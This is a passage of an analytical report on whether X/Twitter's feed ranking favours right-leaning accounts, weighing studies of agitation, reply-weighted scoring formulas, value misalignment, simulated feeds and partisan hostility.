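Other researchers could measure the gap while controlling for posting style and network position. Milli, Carroll and colleagues say in their online code repository, *smilli/twitter*, that they will share the feed data on request. Anyone repeating the analysis would also have to label the posts for agitation and obtain a record of Musk's replies and reposts.

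### How left- and right-leaning accounts differed

A characteristic can explain a gap between two groups only if it affects reach and is more common in one of them. The researchers' figures for the 2,667 accounts show which characteristics are more common in one group.

| | Left-leaning | Neutral | Right-leaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of accounts | 671 | 1,408 | 588 |
| Average share of agitating posts | 22% | 12% | 30% |
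| Average share of political posts | 49% | 23% | 51% |
| Accounts that Musk replied to or reposted | 4.2% | 6.4% | 16.8% |
| Verified businesses | 9.1% | 18.0% | 8.8% |
| Verified government accounts | 3.3% | 2.1% | 2.2% |
| Twitter Blue subscribers | 22.8% | 25.3% | 31.0% |

How often accounts posted about politics explains almost none of the gap between left and right, because the two sides did so at similar rates. The difference of two percentage points is not significant (p = 0.65). Business verification does not explain the gap either. Verified businesses lost reach, but they made up about 9% of accounts on each side. Twitter Blue subscribers were more common on the right, but subscribing had no detectable effect.

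That leaves agitation, contact with Musk, and the use of links and other media as the main candidates. The researchers do not break down the use of links and other media by political leaning.

Musk had replied to or reposted 99 of the 588 right-leaning accounts and 28 of the 671 left-leaning ones, a difference of 12.7 percentage points. Multiplying this difference by 1.5 viewers gives an estimate that his attention would put the average right-leaning account about 0.19 viewers ahead of the average left-leaning one, in a sample of 376 people.

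Nearly all of that comes from the right's advantage of 0.16 viewers over neutral accounts. Left-leaning accounts received slightly less attention from Musk than neutral ones, which reduced their audience by only about 0.03 viewers. This helps explain why the controls removed the right's gain but not the left's loss.

The estimate assumes that Musk's attention caused the whole 1.5-viewer difference and helped both sides equally. But he may have tended to reply to accounts that were already doing well. It is also debatable whether attention from a platform's owner counts as something an account does.

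The two sides' average shares of agitating posts differed by eight percentage points. This gap is statistically significant but small compared with the variation within each side, where the standard deviation was about 30 points. Many left-leaning accounts therefore had a higher share of agitating posts than many right-leaning ones.

The difference was also concentrated among Twitter Blue subscribers, where the right's share of agitating posts was 17 points higher than the left's. It was about five points higher among unverified accounts, which were the majority on both sides, and about four points higher among businesses, but neither of those differences was significant.

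Agitation cannot explain why left-leaning accounts did worse than neutral ones, because they posted nearly twice as much agitating content, which should have helped them. They also posted twice as much about politics, which should have hurt them, but the regression already controls for that. The remaining gap must come from political stance, some unmeasured behaviour or the way the researchers measured reach.

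The 217 accounts Musk had replied to or reposted were also significantly more agitating than a random sample of 217 accounts he had not. The regression can separate his attention from the accounts' agitation only because some calm accounts had his attention and many agitating ones did not.

### Agitating accounts that avoid politics

The main regression assumes that agitation has the same effect for every account, whatever its politics. Efstratiou and colleagues tested this in an exploratory analysis that split accounts at the median, once by how political they were and once by how much they agitated. At least half of the accounts had no agitating posts, so a single one put an account in the agitating group.

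The effects of agitating posts and the amount of political content depended on an account's political leaning (p = 0.03). Right-leaning accounts that were agitating but not very political did better than any other group. Among right-leaning accounts with no agitating posts, the amount of political content made no difference. Among neutral accounts, the less political ones did better, but their advantage was smaller if they were agitating.

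In its simplest form, the behavioural-incentive explanation implies that the same conduct should bring the same reward on both sides, but here it did not. Right-leaning accounts may have been better at writing agitating posts about celebrities, crime or sport, which may appeal to a broader audience than posts about elections. Alternatively, ranking may have treated the same conduct differently depending on who was posting.

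The evidence for either is weak. The researchers tried this analysis only after seeing their main results, and it leaves out Musk's attention, verification and links. The agitating group is also a crude category. An account with 100 posts in the data has far more chances to have an agitating one than an account with three, so the group partly consists of accounts that the feeds showed often.

### How well the study measured agitation

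To check the agitation labels, one of the researchers read 200 randomly chosen posts without seeing the model's answers. The model scored an F1 of 0.7 against this person's judgements. F1 combines the share of flagged posts that were agitating with the share of agitating posts that the model flagged. If both shares were 70%, which would give an F1 of 0.7, three in ten of the flagged posts were not agitating according to the researcher, and the model missed three in ten of those that were.

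Only one person labelled the posts, so we can't tell how often two people would agree on what stirs up conflict. The researchers also do not report whether the model was equally accurate for left- and right-leaning posts. If it was better at detecting agitation on one side, the adjustment for agitation would be too large for that side and too small for the other.

The model used only the text of each post, so it would have missed a provocative video with a bland caption or a meme whose whole message was in the picture. If one side relied more on images and video, the study would underestimate how agitating its accounts were.

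Random errors in the labels usually make a characteristic look less important than it is, so the regression only partly adjusts for it. With better labels, the regression might explain more of the remaining gap between left and right.

Another problem works in the opposite direction. The researchers calculated each account's share of agitating posts from the posts that appeared in participants' feeds, including ranked feeds. If ranking favours agitating posts, the posts it selects will make an account look more agitating than it is.

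Suppose two accounts each write agitating posts 20% of the time, and the chronological feeds show ten posts by each, including two agitating ones. The ranked feeds show no posts by the first account, so its measured share of agitating posts is 20%. They show ten more posts by the second account, five of them agitating, which raises its measured share to 7 out of 20, or 35%. The second account appears to have gained reach because it was more agitating, although the two accounts behaved identically.

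Calculating each account's share of agitating posts partly from the ranked feed could make the behavioural explanation look stronger than it is. If right-leaning accounts gained reach for some unrelated reason, more of their measured posts would come from the ranked feed, and the accounts would seem more agitating. Adjusting for agitation would then remove part of an advantage that their behaviour did not cause. Calculating the share only from posts in the chronological feed, or from everything an account published during the period, would largely avoid the problem.

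### Why widely followed accounts could lose more

Part of the left's loss may be arithmetic. An account can lose only as many viewers as it has in the chronological feed, and the ranked feeds contained far fewer accounts. If each account is counted once for every participant who saw it, the chronological feeds had 31,900 sightings and the ranked feeds had 17,700, or 55% as many.

If ranking had cut every account's audience to 55% of its size, an account with 40 viewers would have lost 18, and one with four would have lost about two. Left-leaning accounts tended to have more viewers in the chronological feeds, so they would have lost more viewers on average even if the ranking system treated everyone alike.

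The researchers tried to allow for this by including each account's total number of Twitter followers in the regression, but that is an imperfect substitute for its number of followers among the 376 participants. A Brazilian footballer might have 50 million followers and only three in the sample, while an American podcast with 200,000 might have 20. The researchers did not include the number of participants who followed each account, although they had used it to assign political labels and decide which accounts to keep. Adding it would show how much of the left's loss is explained by how many participants followed each account. The same problem affects the raw gap in viewers, but not the comparison with participants' follows, which uses shares of the feed.

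The regression also leaves out how often an account posts. An account that posts every ten minutes is nearly always among the newest posts in a chronological feed, and it loses that advantage when an algorithm chooses what to show. Milli and colleagues think this is probably why news outlets lost so much reach. Efstratiou and colleagues report that left-leaning accounts as a group posted about as much each day as right-leaning ones in these data, but that does not show whether individual accounts with the same style and verification posted equally often.

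### Which accounts and users the results cover

The regression covers 2,667 accounts, at most 12% of those people saw, since about 22,900 appeared in the chronological feeds alone. The researchers reasonably dropped accounts that fewer than three participants followed, because there is little evidence about the politics of an account that only one participant follows. Nearly half of the accounts they kept have a left or right label, compared with about a tenth of all accounts.

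The accounts the researchers dropped from the regression include many that the ranked feed showed to people who did not follow them. An account with two followers in the sample could have reached 25 participants this way and still be excluded. If ranking favours one side mainly by recommending accounts to strangers, the study could miss much of the effect. The researchers repeated the analysis with minimums of four and five followers, and all the effects kept the same direction. Those stricter limits exclude even more accounts with few followers, so they do not address this concern.

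The measurements for the 2,667 accounts are also not fully independent, because they all come from the same 376 people. If a few participants had unusual ranked feeds, dozens of the accounts they followed would gain or lose viewers together. The researchers' standard errors allow for some accounts varying more than others, but not for shared viewers, so the p-values probably understate the uncertainty. This affects the finding of no advantage for the right, the finding of a loss for the left, and the rough test of the gap between them.

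The participants came from an online panel. Milli and colleagues report that 53% of the full sample were under 35, compared with 33% of regular Twitter users in a 2020 national survey. The matching balanced the two political sides but did not make the sample representative of Twitter's users.

The feeds also cover only 17 days, less than four months after Musk bought Twitter. He was unusually prominent in them, and a measure of contact with him would have meant little in 2020, when Twitter's researchers found a gap between parties. Efstratiou and colleagues say they cannot be confident that their results apply before the purchase or after Twitter became X.

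## Can a ranking system that ignores politics still favour one side?

A ranking system that predicts users' reactions can favour one side without any information about politics if it counts a reaction that one side's posts provoke more often. X's published scoring formula could have this effect because for years it gave replies far more weight than likes, and people reply to posts that annoy them as well as to posts they enjoy. There is good evidence that ranking on X has favoured angry and hostile posts, but weaker evidence that this produced the political gap.

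### The scoring formula

For each post that might appear in a user's feed, X's model estimates the probability that the user will like it, reply to it, repost it and so on. The system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

score = sum of (weight × probability)

Posts with higher scores go nearer the top. Twitter published its weights in 2023, which no major platform had done before, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* A like had a weight of 0.5, a repost 1 and a reply 13.5, as listed in Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership*. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, give the same three figures. Twitter had already revised them by then. In the first version, a reply was worth 27 reposts, according to Messing (2023),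 in *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*

Li and Gao also report that X cut the reply weight to 5 in the weights it published in August 2026. The table applies both sets of weights to two imaginary posts, one calm and one agitating. The user is more likely to like the calm post and to argue with the agitating one.

| | Calm post | Agitating post |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a like | 10% | 4% |
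| Probability of a reply | 0.5% | 2% |
| Likes: 0.5 × probability | 0.050 | 0.020 |
| Replies in 2023: 13.5 × probability | 0.068 | 0.270 |
| **Score in 2023** | **0.118** | **0.290** |
| Replies in August 2026: 5 × probability | 0.025 | 0.100 |
| **Score in August 2026** | **0.075** | **0.120** |

Under the 2023 weights, the agitating post scores about two and a half times as much as the calm one, although the user is less than half as likely to like it. The lower reply weight narrows the gap but doesn't close it. For these two posts, the agitating one scores higher whenever the reply weight is above 2.

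The formula applies these weights to one user's predicted behaviour, not to past reactions, so a weight of 13.5 does not make every reply a post receives worth 27 likes. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains, in a walk-through of the August 2026 code, that rare actions need large weights to have any influence on the score. In the example, likes still supply over 40% of the calm post's 2023 score.

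The formula also subtracts points for predicted negative reactions, such as reporting a post. JOPR puts the weight for a report at 234, against 0.5 for a like. With the 2026 weights, the agitating post would lose its lead if the user were 0.02 percentage points more likely to report it than the calm one. So whether agitating posts rank higher depends on how often they make people argue relative to how often they make them complain.

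### Likes in place of replies

Li and Gao analyse the formula mathematically. They ask how much of one kind of engagement can make up for a lack of another, and measure this with the marginal rate of substitution:

rate = (effect on the score of a small rise in the probability of a like) ÷ (effect of an equal rise in the probability of a reply)

When the score is a weighted sum, this rate is one weight divided by the other. With the 2023 weights it is 0.5 ÷ 13.5, or 1/27, for every post. A post that loses 0.1 percentage points of reply probability keeps the same score if it gains 2.7 points of like probability. A post that nobody is likely to answer can still reach the top of the feed if enough people are likely to like or repost it.

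This lets provocative posts succeed either by starting arguments or by getting quick approval from people who already agree. Li and Gao found that posts linking to unreliable websites mostly get quick approval. Among posts from the 2024 US election with the same total engagement, replies made up on average 33.0% of the engagement with posts linking to unreliable sites, compared with 46.4% for posts linking to reliable ones.

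In Li and Gao's simulation of X's ranking system, changing the weights did little to reduce the extra exposure of posts from unreliable sites, and sometimes increased it. X's cut in the reply weight may therefore have changed the mix of posts less than its size suggests. Li and Gao got better results with a rule that holds a post back unless it is predicted to get enough replies and quote posts, which they classify as slower, more thoughtful reactions than likes. But angry quarrels also generate replies, so a rule meant to hold back misinformation could promote agitating posts.

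Their labels describe how reliable websites are, not their politics. Messing writes that conservative accounts tend to share more misinformation than liberal ones on both Twitter and Facebook. If so, a formula that lets likes and reposts substitute for replies could help the right even when right-wing posts start no more arguments than left-wing ones.

### How large a gap agitation could produce

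Efstratiou and colleagues report that, on average, 30% of posts on the right and 22% on the left were agitating. We can use these shares to estimate roughly how large a gap a preference for such posts could produce.

If each side had 1,000 posts with those shares, and ranking made an agitating post twice as likely to be shown as a calm one, each agitating post would count double. The right's 700 calm posts and 300 agitating ones would give it a weighted total of 1,300. The left's 780 calm posts and 220 agitating ones would give it 1,220. Right-leaning posts would therefore be about 7% more likely to appear, on average, than left-leaning posts.

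In the summer of 2023, Gauthier and colleagues measured a gap about twice as large, a relative advantage of about 14% for conservative posts. A difference of eight percentage points in agitation would produce that gap only if ranking made an agitating post nearly four times as likely to appear as a calm one.

Measured effects are smaller. Morosini and colleagues found that in late 2024, polarising posts took up about a third more of the ranked feed than of the chronological one. That corresponds to a factor of roughly one and a half, which would give the right an advantage of 3% or 4%.

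This calculation combines studies from different years that use different definitions. It also uses averages across accounts, although a few accounts supply much of what people see. Errors in labelling agitation could also have hidden part of the difference between the two sides. Even so, the calculation suggests that agitation alone is too weak to explain the gap. If the behavioural-incentive explanation is right, other differences, such as network position or how readers respond, must also contribute.

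### Political labels in the published code

Twitter's 2023 code labelled whether a post's author was a Democrat, a Republican, a "power user" or Elon Musk. Messing found that the labels fed statistics in the system Twitter had used to test product changes and decide whether to launch them. He infers that the party labels let staff check whether a change affected prominent Democrats and Republicans equally. Twitter soon deleted this code, which it described as a way to measure how often the platform showed posts from particular groups of users.

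On this reading, the ranking system did not use the labels to score posts, but they could still have shaped it indirectly. Messing points out that if a change had to treat the two parties equally before it could launch, that requirement could affect which safety features reached users. For example, the company might drop a measure against misinformation because it reduced the reach of more Republican accounts than Democratic ones, even if the measure applied the same standard to everyone.

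The same code doubled the scores of posts by paying Twitter Blue subscribers for users who did not follow them and quadrupled the scores for users who did. Doubling a post's score does not necessarily double its audience, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay. The rule ignores politics, but it could have widened the political gap because more right-leaning accounts subscribed. However, Efstratiou and colleagues detected no effect of subscribing on reach.

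X has since replaced much of the system. In January 2026, it published code for a new version and said it had removed every hand-engineered feature, meaning the facts about a post or user that engineers choose for a model to consider, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). The new model is based on Grok, and the system still combines its predictions using weights, according to the description X published with the code. In May, X added a version of the system that outsiders can run from start to finish and new code for analysing the content of posts, according to its release notes (X, 2026).

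The August release went further by including the code that affects whether a post is visible in the "For you" feed, as Hutchinson (2026) reports in *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning*. It also included the weights, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*.

JOPR's writer, who read this code with the help of AI, describes a score made up of about sixty predictions and mentions none about an author's political leaning. The writer does describe one explicitly political rule, a filter that removes certain posts from recommendations during Brazil's 2026 elections to comply with the country's electoral law. The filter treats posts from accounts the user follows differently.

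### What the code leaves out

Even the complete code would not show whether ranking favours one side, because the probabilities come from a model trained on users' past behaviour. If users mostly argue with conservative posts, the model will predict more replies to conservative posts. The same code would predict more replies to liberal posts if it were trained on a platform where users mostly argue with those. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay notes that two algorithms trained on the same data will generally behave more alike than one algorithm trained on two sets of data.

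When Twitter released its code in 2023, it withheld the trained models and the data because both could reveal private information about users. Without them, nobody outside the company could use the code to find out why a particular post had reached a particular person. Messing notes that Twitter had also raised the price of large-scale access to its data to about $500,000 a year, which made it harder for researchers to study the results instead.

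Keith Coleman, X's vice-president of product, told TechCrunch that outsiders could now run some of the company's systems themselves, including the ranker. A researcher could give the ranker two posts that differ only in their politics and compare the scores. But the scores also depend on the reader, because the system combines a user's recent activity with a stored numerical profile of that user, according to JOPR. A realistic test would therefore need the histories of many real users, as well as the posts competing for places in their feeds.

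A system without political labels can also respond to politics. If someone often likes posts by Republican senators, a model that predicts likes will probably score other Republican politicians highly for that person. It has learned a political preference from the person's behaviour. This is ordinary personalisation, and it can happen on both sides equally. But removing hand-engineered features makes the system harder to check, because less of its behaviour is written in code that people can read. Leibniz-HBI doubts that publishing part of the code will bring clarity, partly because Grok's role in choosing posts is unclear.

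Outsiders also have to trust that X runs the code it publishes. In July 2026, Musk promised to invite outside reviewers to check this once the company finished a security review, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026).

### Anger and hostility in the ranked feed

The feeds themselves are better evidence of what ranking favours. Milli and colleagues asked their 806 participants to rate the posts from both of their feeds, shown in random order. Participants judged the emotions each author expressed, how the post made them feel and whether they wanted to see posts like it. For political posts, they also said whether the author was hostile to their political opponents and how they felt about each side after reading.

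The table shows how the ranked feed differed from the chronological one. The unit is the standard deviation, which measures how much each outcome varied in the chronological feed. All the differences are statistically significant.

| Outcome | Difference in the ranked feed |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by authors, all posts | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by authors, political posts | +0.75 |
| Distance of political posts from the centre | +0.24 |
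| Hostility to a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader's feelings about their own side | +0.08 |
| Reader wants to see such posts, all posts | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such posts, political posts | −0.18 |

Ranking increased anger most, and the increase was larger among political posts. The political effects appeared in left- and right-leaning participants separately, except that left-leaning participants' feelings about their own side did not change significantly. The study measured how far posts were from the political centre in either direction, so it shows that ranking favoured partisan posts but not which side gained.

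As the final row shows, participants rated the political posts chosen by the algorithm lower than those in the chronological feed, which suggests that the algorithm did not simply give people what they wanted. Yet Twitter's own tests had found that ranking made people spend more time on the platform. Some participants may have enjoyed angry posts and not wanted to admit it, which surveys can't easily rule out.

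Milli and colleagues then took the roughly twenty posts each person had rated and built a third feed from the ten that person most wanted to see. This feed contained less anger and hostility than the ranked feed, mostly because it had fewer posts by the other side and fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common.

A platform may not need hostile posts to keep people active. Milli and colleagues cite another team's experiment in which moving hostile posts down the feed did not reduce how often people liked or shared posts. But likes and shares would understate the engagement hostile posts bring if those posts mainly attract replies.

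### Replies to posts that clash with a user's values

In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (2026), Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues looked more closely at replies. They measured whether ranking favours posts expressing the values a user holds, which is broader than 404 Media's summary that the study showed Democrats get more ragebait.

In September and October 2024, the researchers collected the feeds of 715 American X users and surveyed them about 19 basic values, such as tradition, security, caring and concern for nature. They used a language model they had trained on human ratings to identify the values expressed in each post. They then estimated which values made a post from a followed account more likely to appear in the ranked feed. This analysis excluded recommendations from accounts the user didn't follow.

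The study used a rank correlation to compare a user's values with those in the feed. The correlation is 1 if the feed favours values in the same order as the user ranks their importance, −1 if the order is reversed and 0 if there is no relationship.

| | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Values favoured by ranking | −0.229 | −0.041 |
| Values favoured by ranking, repeat study | −0.199 | 0.037 |
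| Values in posts the user liked | 0.254 | 0.222 |
| Values in posts the user reposted | 0.408 | 0.284 |
| Values in posts the user replied to | −0.070 | 0.056 |

People mostly followed accounts that shared their values, with an average correlation of 0.302 and no difference between the parties. Ranking then selected posts that matched those values less closely, particularly for Democrats. It favoured posts expressing tradition, conformity and security, and disfavoured those expressing care for other people and nature.

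The paper describes a single estimate of how strongly ranking favoured each value. If that estimate is the same for all users, the difference between the parties does not show that X chose different kinds of posts for Democrats and Republicans. Republicans may care more about the values that ranking favoured for everyone.

Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies explain the mismatch. People liked and reposted content that matched their values, but Democrats tended to reply to posts that clashed with theirs. If the system treats those replies as a sign of interest, it will show Democrats more posts of the same kind, which will provoke more replies. In Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), Michael Bernstein, one of the researchers, says that platforms mistake angry reactions for a desire to see more. The article overstates the result when it says that people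 engage more with posts they disagree with than with posts they find agreeable. The study found this pattern only for replies, and on average only among Democrats.

The evidence on replies is thin. The researchers recorded 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people over 24 hours, of which 6.8%, or about 65, were replies. They say others still need to test the proposed cause in a larger experiment.

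Stronger support comes from Nikita Bier, X's former head of product. He said the model that predicts replies had been the largest contributor to ragebait, 404 Media reported in August 2026. X knew that angry replies were causing people to see more of the posts that provoked them. Bier said the company had responded in July by giving predicted replies 15 times as much weight for friends' posts, and that ragebait had fallen by an order of magnitude.

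The published code shows a smaller change than Bier described. According to JOPR, when two people follow each other and the post is an original one, the code adds 15 to the normal reply weight of 5, making it four times as large. Posts from accounts the user doesn't follow also lose a quarter of their score. In the earlier example, the calm post would now score 0.15 if a friend wrote it, which ranks it above the agitating post, at 0.09 if a stranger wrote it. A change like this could also narrow or widen the political gap, but Bier did not say how it affected left- and right-leaning accounts.

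### How the audience can create a gap

The replies a post gets depend on its readers as well as its writer. Two accounts could post in the same way and still get different scores because their opponents reply differently.

Imagine a left-wing post and a right-wing post that are equally agitating. Readers have a 10% chance of liking the post from their own side and a 1% chance of replying to it. They never like the other side's post. Left-leaning readers have a 3% chance of replying to it, but right-leaning readers have only a 1% chance. The 2023 weights for likes and replies give these scores:

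| | Left-leaning reader | Right-leaning reader |
|---|---|---|
| Left-wing post | 0.185 | 0.135 |
| Right-wing post | 0.405 | 0.185 |

The right-wing post ranks higher for both readers because right-leaning readers like it and left-leaning readers argue with it. In a real feed, this would look like the effect Morosini and colleagues found, where ranking increased right-leaning posts by almost the same amount for users on both sides. Their AI-driven accounts did not write replies, so they did not cause the increase by arguing. But X's model could have treated them like real users with similar histories who argued.

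Nobody has shown that left-leaning users reply to opponents more often than right-leaning users do. Ziv Epstein, the lead researcher on the values study, told 404 Media that Democrats may engage more with posts they disagree with, or that X may have more right-wing content for them to come across. In the second case, Democrats would see more posts to argue with even if both sides were equally argumentative.

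The regression by Efstratiou and colleagues measured how accounts posted but not how different readers reacted. If opponents' replies helped the right, a gap between left and right would remain after the researchers controlled for agitation. That gap could look like a preference for right-wing views, even though the system only predicted replies. The simplest behavioural explanation would not account for it either, because the two sides would have posted in the same way.

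### A simulated feed that predicts only likes and reposts

Researchers can't remove every other influence from X's feed, but they can build a simpler one. In *Auditing the audits*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2024) simulated a version of Twitter that ranked posts solely for engagement. They trained their models on data from volunteers whose browser extension had recorded 16.7 million appearances of posts, 91,129 likes and 20,724 reposts.

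The models estimated how likely a user was to like a post and how likely they were to repost it, using information such as the post's age, how similar its author was to authors the user had recently liked, and how many accounts the user and author both followed. The post's score was the sum of the two probabilities. The researchers then simulated daily visits by 6,363 real French accounts over 15 days in March 2023, each with a ranked feed and a chronological one. Both feeds contained only posts written or reposted by accounts the user followed.

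Across all users, members of parliament from the mainstream right gained more from ranking than those from the mainstream left, as in Twitter's 2020 experiment. But when Bouchaud and Ramaciotti divided users by political leaning, they found that ranking favoured politicians close to each user's own views, rather than the right in general.

The two results can both be true if the audiences differ. In the following example, ranking increases each party's audience by 60% among its own supporters and cuts it by 40% among its opponents.

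| | Left party | Right party |
|---|---|---|
| Supporters reached, chronological feed | 100 | 150 |
| Opponents reached, chronological feed | 100 | 50 |
| Supporters reached, ranked feed | 160 | 240 |
| Opponents reached, ranked feed | 60 | 30 |
| Total change in reach | +10% | +35% |

The ranking system applies the same rule to both parties, but the right-wing party gains more because more of its audience already supports it. This can happen even if the two parties post in the same tone.

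The simulation reproduces the direction of one result in one country, the advantage of mainstream right-wing politicians across all users. It does not show that Twitter's gap arose in the same way. The real system also predicted replies and recommended posts from accounts users did not follow. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti left out both, and their models did not adjust to what users did in earlier simulated visits. Their data covered, on average, only about two-thirds of the accounts each user followed.

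The simulation also doesn't match what researchers later found on X. If ranking only brought people more of what they agreed with, left-leaning users should have seen fewer right-leaning posts. But Democrats saw more right-leaning accounts than expected from the accounts they followed in February 2023, and the left-leaning accounts in Morosini and colleagues' study saw more right-leaning posts in November 2024. Predicted likes and reposts are unlikely to explain this, because people mostly like and repost what they agree with, but predicted replies might. Adding predicted replies to the simulated score would show whether right-leaning posts also gain among left-leaning users.

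## Do left- and right-leaning accounts post differently, and does ranking encourage it?

The explanation that ranking rewards how accounts behave requires the two sides to post differently. American politicians do, but the more hostile side changes over time, because the party that does not hold the presidency tends to attack more. People also share angry and hostile posts more than other posts. It is much less certain that the extra shares lead anyone to write more of them.

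### Attacks by politicians

One of the largest recent differences is in personal attacks. *Entrepreneurs of conflict* (2026) covers the US Congress from January 2023 to January 2025. The researchers used a large language model to separate attacks on a person's character from criticism of policy in 2.2 million floor speeches, press releases, newsletters and posts on X. Republicans made personal attacks 2.7 times as often as Democrats, according to *Do political insults pay off?* (2026), an article about the study. Most members of both parties made few, but some attacked at more than ten times the average rate, so a small number of people account for much of the party averages.

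Other measures give the opposite result. Macdonald, Hua and Russell, in *Rage on the Record* (2026), searched 2.2 million congressional tweets for angry language and found that Democrats were mostly responsible for its increase. Russell said in an interview that the difference between the parties was not huge (Dolan, *Democrats are disproportionately driving the rise in angry congressional tweets, study finds*, 2026).

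*Political Elites in the Attention Economy* (2024) compares legislators across US states. On Twitter, 47.1% of Democrats and 32.6% of Republicans posted something uncivil, and Democrats posted almost twice as many uncivil tweets on average, though such tweets made up only 0.8% of the total. On Facebook, Republicans posted more uncivil content in almost every state, but the researchers found only 277 examples.

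These studies use different measures and cover different years. Much of their disagreement disappears when each result is matched with the president's party at the time. The table adds two Pew Research Center analyses of Congress, the first as reported in Mother Jones' *Pew* (2017) and the second from the center's own *Taking Sides on Facebook*.

| What researchers measured | President's party | Result |
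|---|---|---|
| Disagreement in press releases and Facebook posts, under Obama | Democratic | Three times as common from the average Republican |
| Opposition on Facebook after Trump's election in 2016 | Republican | Democrats voiced over twice as much as Republicans had under Obama |
| Uncivil tweets by legislators, 2020 | Republican | Higher rate among Democrats |
| Personal attacks in Congress, 2023–24 | Democratic | 2.7 times as common among Republicans |

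The best evidence on this point follows the same politicians through changes of government. In *Blameocracy*, Bilotta, Binetti and Manferdini (2025) analysed 4.2 million tweets by 900 members of Congress between 2012 and 2023. They trained a model to find tweets that credit a political actor with a good outcome or blame one for a bad outcome, then calculated the share that assigned blame. After Trump won in 2016, that share rose by 40% among Democrats and fell by 20% among Republicans. After Biden won in 2020, it rose by 40% among Republicans and fell by 30% among Democrats. The comparison is within individual politicians, so newly elected members do not explain these changes.

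Party still mattered somewhat. Republicans blamed more than Democrats did when in opposition, and Democrats blamed more than Republicans did when in power.

The pattern also appears in Europe. *Negativity Spreads Faster* (2022) compares tweets by members of parliament in the United Kingdom, Spain and Greece in 2021. In all three countries, tweets from governing parties' members were more positive than those from their opponents, although the right governed in the United Kingdom and Greece and the left in Spain.

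### What this means for the 2020 gap

Twitter ran its own experiment in 2020, when Trump was president and Democrats were in opposition. Huszár and colleagues found that Republicans gained more from ranking than Democrats, and that across countries neither governing nor opposition parties consistently gained more. If the political gap came from ranking that rewarded attacks, Democrats should have gained more than Republicans, and opposition parties generally more than governing ones. The British Conservatives, who gained more than Labour, were also in power, and a year later their tweets were clearly more positive than Labour's.

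This is good evidence against the simplest version of the behavioural-incentive explanation, that the right gains because its politicians are more hostile, but it is not conclusive. Nobody has measured agitation in the posts from Twitter's experiment, and agitation is different from rudeness, negativity and blame. The parties could also have behaved differently in other ways.

Efstratiou and colleagues used data from February 2023, when Biden was president. The higher share of agitating posts they found on the right may therefore partly reflect the right being out of power. If so, the difference should have narrowed or reversed after Trump returned to office in January 2025, and so should any gap in amplification that depended on it. But few of the accounts in their regression belonged to politicians, and other people's anger does not follow elections so closely.

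### Ordinary users

*Emotions and Policy Views* (Algan, Davoine and colleagues, 2025) measured anger in 690,000 tweets about policy that ordinary users posted between 2013 and 2025. The study repeated the analysis with 6.4 million tweets from 15,493 users matched to US voter records. Anger rose sharply from 2016 among both Democrats and Republicans. Politicians' anger rose and fell as the party in power changed, but ordinary users' anger stayed high under Biden, whatever their politics. The angriest users were strong partisans and people who followed many politicians.

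An early draft by Algan and colleagues reported that anger made up nearly 90% of emotional tweets among Republican users and 70% among Democratic ones. The sample consisted of the 762 users who most often retweeted the official party accounts, so the result is weak evidence about less committed users.

Liberals and conservatives also differ in the toxicity of what they share. *Liberals and conservatives share information differently on social media* (Chang, Druckman and colleagues, 2025) studied retweets of 1.29 million tweets that members of Congress posted between 2009 and 2019. The statements liberals retweeted scored higher for toxicity, on average, than those conservatives retweeted. A system that ranks posts by predicted reposts could therefore have favoured toxic political posts more in liberals' feeds than in conservatives'.

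X's scoring formula gives replies more weight than likes. *F*** You Biden* (2026) found that during an election period on X, replies to the other party were slightly more toxic than replies to a user's own party, for both parties. Republicans also replied to Democratic posts more often than Democrats replied to Republican ones. This is some evidence against the idea that right-wing posts gain because left-leaning users argue with them more, since a formula that rewards replies would then favour the Democratic posts. The researchers could not tell whether Republicans sought out Democratic posts or X showed them more of those posts.

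The evidence of a difference is most one-sided for low-quality news. *I Won the Election!* (2021) examines tweets to which Twitter attached warning labels around the 2020 US election. Republicans shared 72% of them. The labelled tweets also received more engagement than others, though the researchers did not check whether their content was more sensational. The study depends on Twitter's decisions about what to label. It also covers just two months, an unusual period in which the sitting president was disputing the result of an election he had lost.

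*Partisan Asymmetries in Online Political Activity* (Conover, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2012) examined more than 18,000 politically active Twitter users around the 2010 midterm elections. Right-leaning users were more politically active than left-leaning users and more tightly connected to one another, which helped political messages travel quickly and widely. Ranking cannot have caused this difference, because Twitter's feed was still chronological. Being out of power in 2010 may have contributed to Republicans' activity, since the researchers say the pattern contrasts with the 2008 campaign.

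### The reward for hostility

Posts about political opponents spread further than posts about allies. *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* (Rathje et al., 2021) analysed 2.73 million Facebook and Twitter posts by politicians and news outlets. Words referring to the other side predicted sharing better than anything else the study measured. They were associated with an increase in shares 4.8 times as large as that for negative language, and 6.7 times as large as that for moral-emotional language, which combines a moral judgement with a feeling. The effect was stronger for politicians than for news outlets.

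Left- and right-leaning accounts received the same reward in shares for these posts, as the behavioural-incentive explanation predicts, although shares reflect readers' choices as well as ranking. Sharing alone would therefore give the right an advantage only if right-leaning accounts wrote more of these posts.

In *The Rise of Anger* (2026), the latest version of the research on emotions, angry tweets by members of Congress or by voters received about 60% more retweets than tweets with no emotion. An earlier analysis by Algan and colleagues compared tweets by the same user on the same topic, which rules out the possibility that angry people simply have larger audiences. It found a 48% advantage for angry tweets by members of Congress.

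Politicians have reasons to attack that are unrelated to social media feeds. *Do political insults pay off?* finds that a legislator who devotes 5% of their communication to personal attacks gets about as much cable news coverage as a colleague who devotes 45% to policy. *Insults Get Attention, Not Results, for Some U.S. Lawmakers*, from the Annenberg School for Communication, reports that attacks bring no matching benefit in fundraising or vote margins. Television coverage could therefore encourage a politician who wants attention to attack as easily as Twitter could.

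### Learning from likes and shares

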